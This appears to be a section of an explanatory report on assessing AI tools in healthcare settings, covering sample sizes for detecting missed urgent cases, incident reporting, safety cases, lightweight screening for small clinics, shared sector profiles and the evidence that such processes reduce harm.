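Small settings need a long time to gather convincing evidence. To be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of urgent cases go unrecognised, the clinic would need roughly 300 urgent cases without a miss. At 30 a month, that would take ten months. Several similar clinics could reach 300 sooner by combining their results, provided they use the same version of the assistant in the same way.

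#### Incident reports

Counts of reported incidents can make the safest setting look the most dangerous. The nurses at the desk catch eight misses a month and could report each one. An app user who wrongly stays at home may recover, go to another hospital or die, and the provider may never hear about it. The nurses could easily file more reports than the app's provider, although the app leaves 100 times as many cases unrecognised.

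The service can look for the missing reports by phoning a random sample of users whom the app told to stay at home. If the 200 missed cases were among 10,000 such users, the service would find about ten by phoning 500 of them, which is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure it exactly.

Reports are also more useful when organisations share them, because a rare error may occur only once at each hospital. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing among the work still to do, along with clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. In the UK, the government encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with the government's digital service, which can then see where to concentrate effort.

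#### A safety case for a stated setting

A safety case brings the evidence together in a form that someone else can challenge. Lee and colleagues describe its three parts as claims, arguments and evidence. For the hospital desk, they might be:

- Claim: when staff enter the symptoms and a nurse sees every patient within 30 minutes, no more than 1% of urgent cases go unrecognised.
- Argument: the assistant and the nurse tend to miss different cases, so few patients get past both.
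- Evidence: results from the silent test, an audit of the nurses' checks, and follow-up of patients sent home.

The claim includes the nurse and the 30 minutes, so nobody could honestly reuse it for the app. The hospital can also use it to decide what to monitor, since the claim no longer holds if patients wait an hour.

Lee and colleagues add that AI often lacks a firm standard of correctness, so assessors compare it with people or older systems that nobody formally certified. At the hospital, doctors may disagree about which patients were urgent. The safety case should state who decided and how often they disagreed, because a claim of 1% means little if the doctors disagree about 5% of patients.

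One proposal is software that updates a safety case whenever new test or monitoring results arrive, together with independent checks of the case and a registry of approved versions. This would help with models that change often. But a team could keep adding evidence without withdrawing the claim that the system is safe, so it should decide beforehand which result would make it suspend the system.

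The people who write a safety case usually want it approved. McDermid and colleagues report that reviewers in established industries are generally more independent when the possible harm is greater. A hospital could have another department review an appointment tool and someone from outside the hospital review the symptom assistant.

### When an organisation cannot assess everything

A small clinic can't carry out all of this for every product it uses. If it had 40 AI tools and each full assessment took five working days, assessing them all would take 200 working days. The clinic might then avoid useful tools.

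It could start with a short screen:

- Could a mistake cause serious or irreversible harm?
- Could it harm people who don't know about the system or can't refuse it?
- Can the system act without someone's approval?
- Would mistakes get past the people who are supposed to catch them?

A tool would need a full assessment if the answer was "yes" or "not sure" to the first question or to two of the others. At ten minutes per tool, the screen would take less than seven hours. If it flagged six tools, the full assessments would take 30 days. The clinic could also fully assess two or three randomly chosen tools that passed, to check whether the screen misses anything important.

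Similar deployments can share most of the work. Ten remote clinics with the same assistant could use one hazard log, one set of test cases and one list of questions for the provider. Each clinic would add a page about its own staff, its internet connection and the distance to the nearest hospital.

Public bodies and industry groups can prepare shared profiles for a whole sector. NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and began planning one for critical infrastructure in April 2026. The OCC's framework for bank examiners covers permitted uses, suppliers and testing, and includes sample risk tiers for grouping uses. The UK government is preparing common risk scenarios and mapping their causes so that each department doesn't have to start from scratch.

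A shared profile saves work, but it can also spread a mistake. If its writers forget that the clinics lose their internet connection in storms, all ten assessments may leave out the same hazard. Someone therefore has to maintain the profile and add what the clinics report.

Some small deployers still won't be able to afford a proper assessment of a high-risk system. Since a limited budget doesn't make the system any safer for their patients, they have reason to choose a product that needs less checking or to ask the provider, which can spread the cost over many customers, to do more.

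### Whether the process reduces harm

The evidence that these processes reduce harm from AI is mostly indirect. A good test would compare organisations that follow such a process with similar ones that don't. NIST developed its framework by consensus, through workshops and public comments. That suggests many people find the steps sensible, but it doesn't show that the steps prevent harm.

McDermid and colleagues think safety engineering has worked well in aerospace and healthcare, even through large changes in technology. Those industries also have regulators who can refuse approval, so risk assessment doesn't account for all of that success. McDermid and colleagues add that safety engineers are struggling to adapt their methods to AI quickly enough.

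According to Bengio and colleagues, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. This is an expert judgement made after the incidents, when causes are easier to see. If it is right, the main problem is that developers don't use these methods. Bengio and colleagues therefore call for stronger incentives and accountability.

The invented temperatures found in Taipei and the biases found in Amsterdam's pilot are more direct evidence, though each case covers only one system. In both cases, trying the system in realistic conditions and being willing to stop provided the protection. An organisation that can carry out only part of the process should probably keep the field trial and shorten the paperwork.
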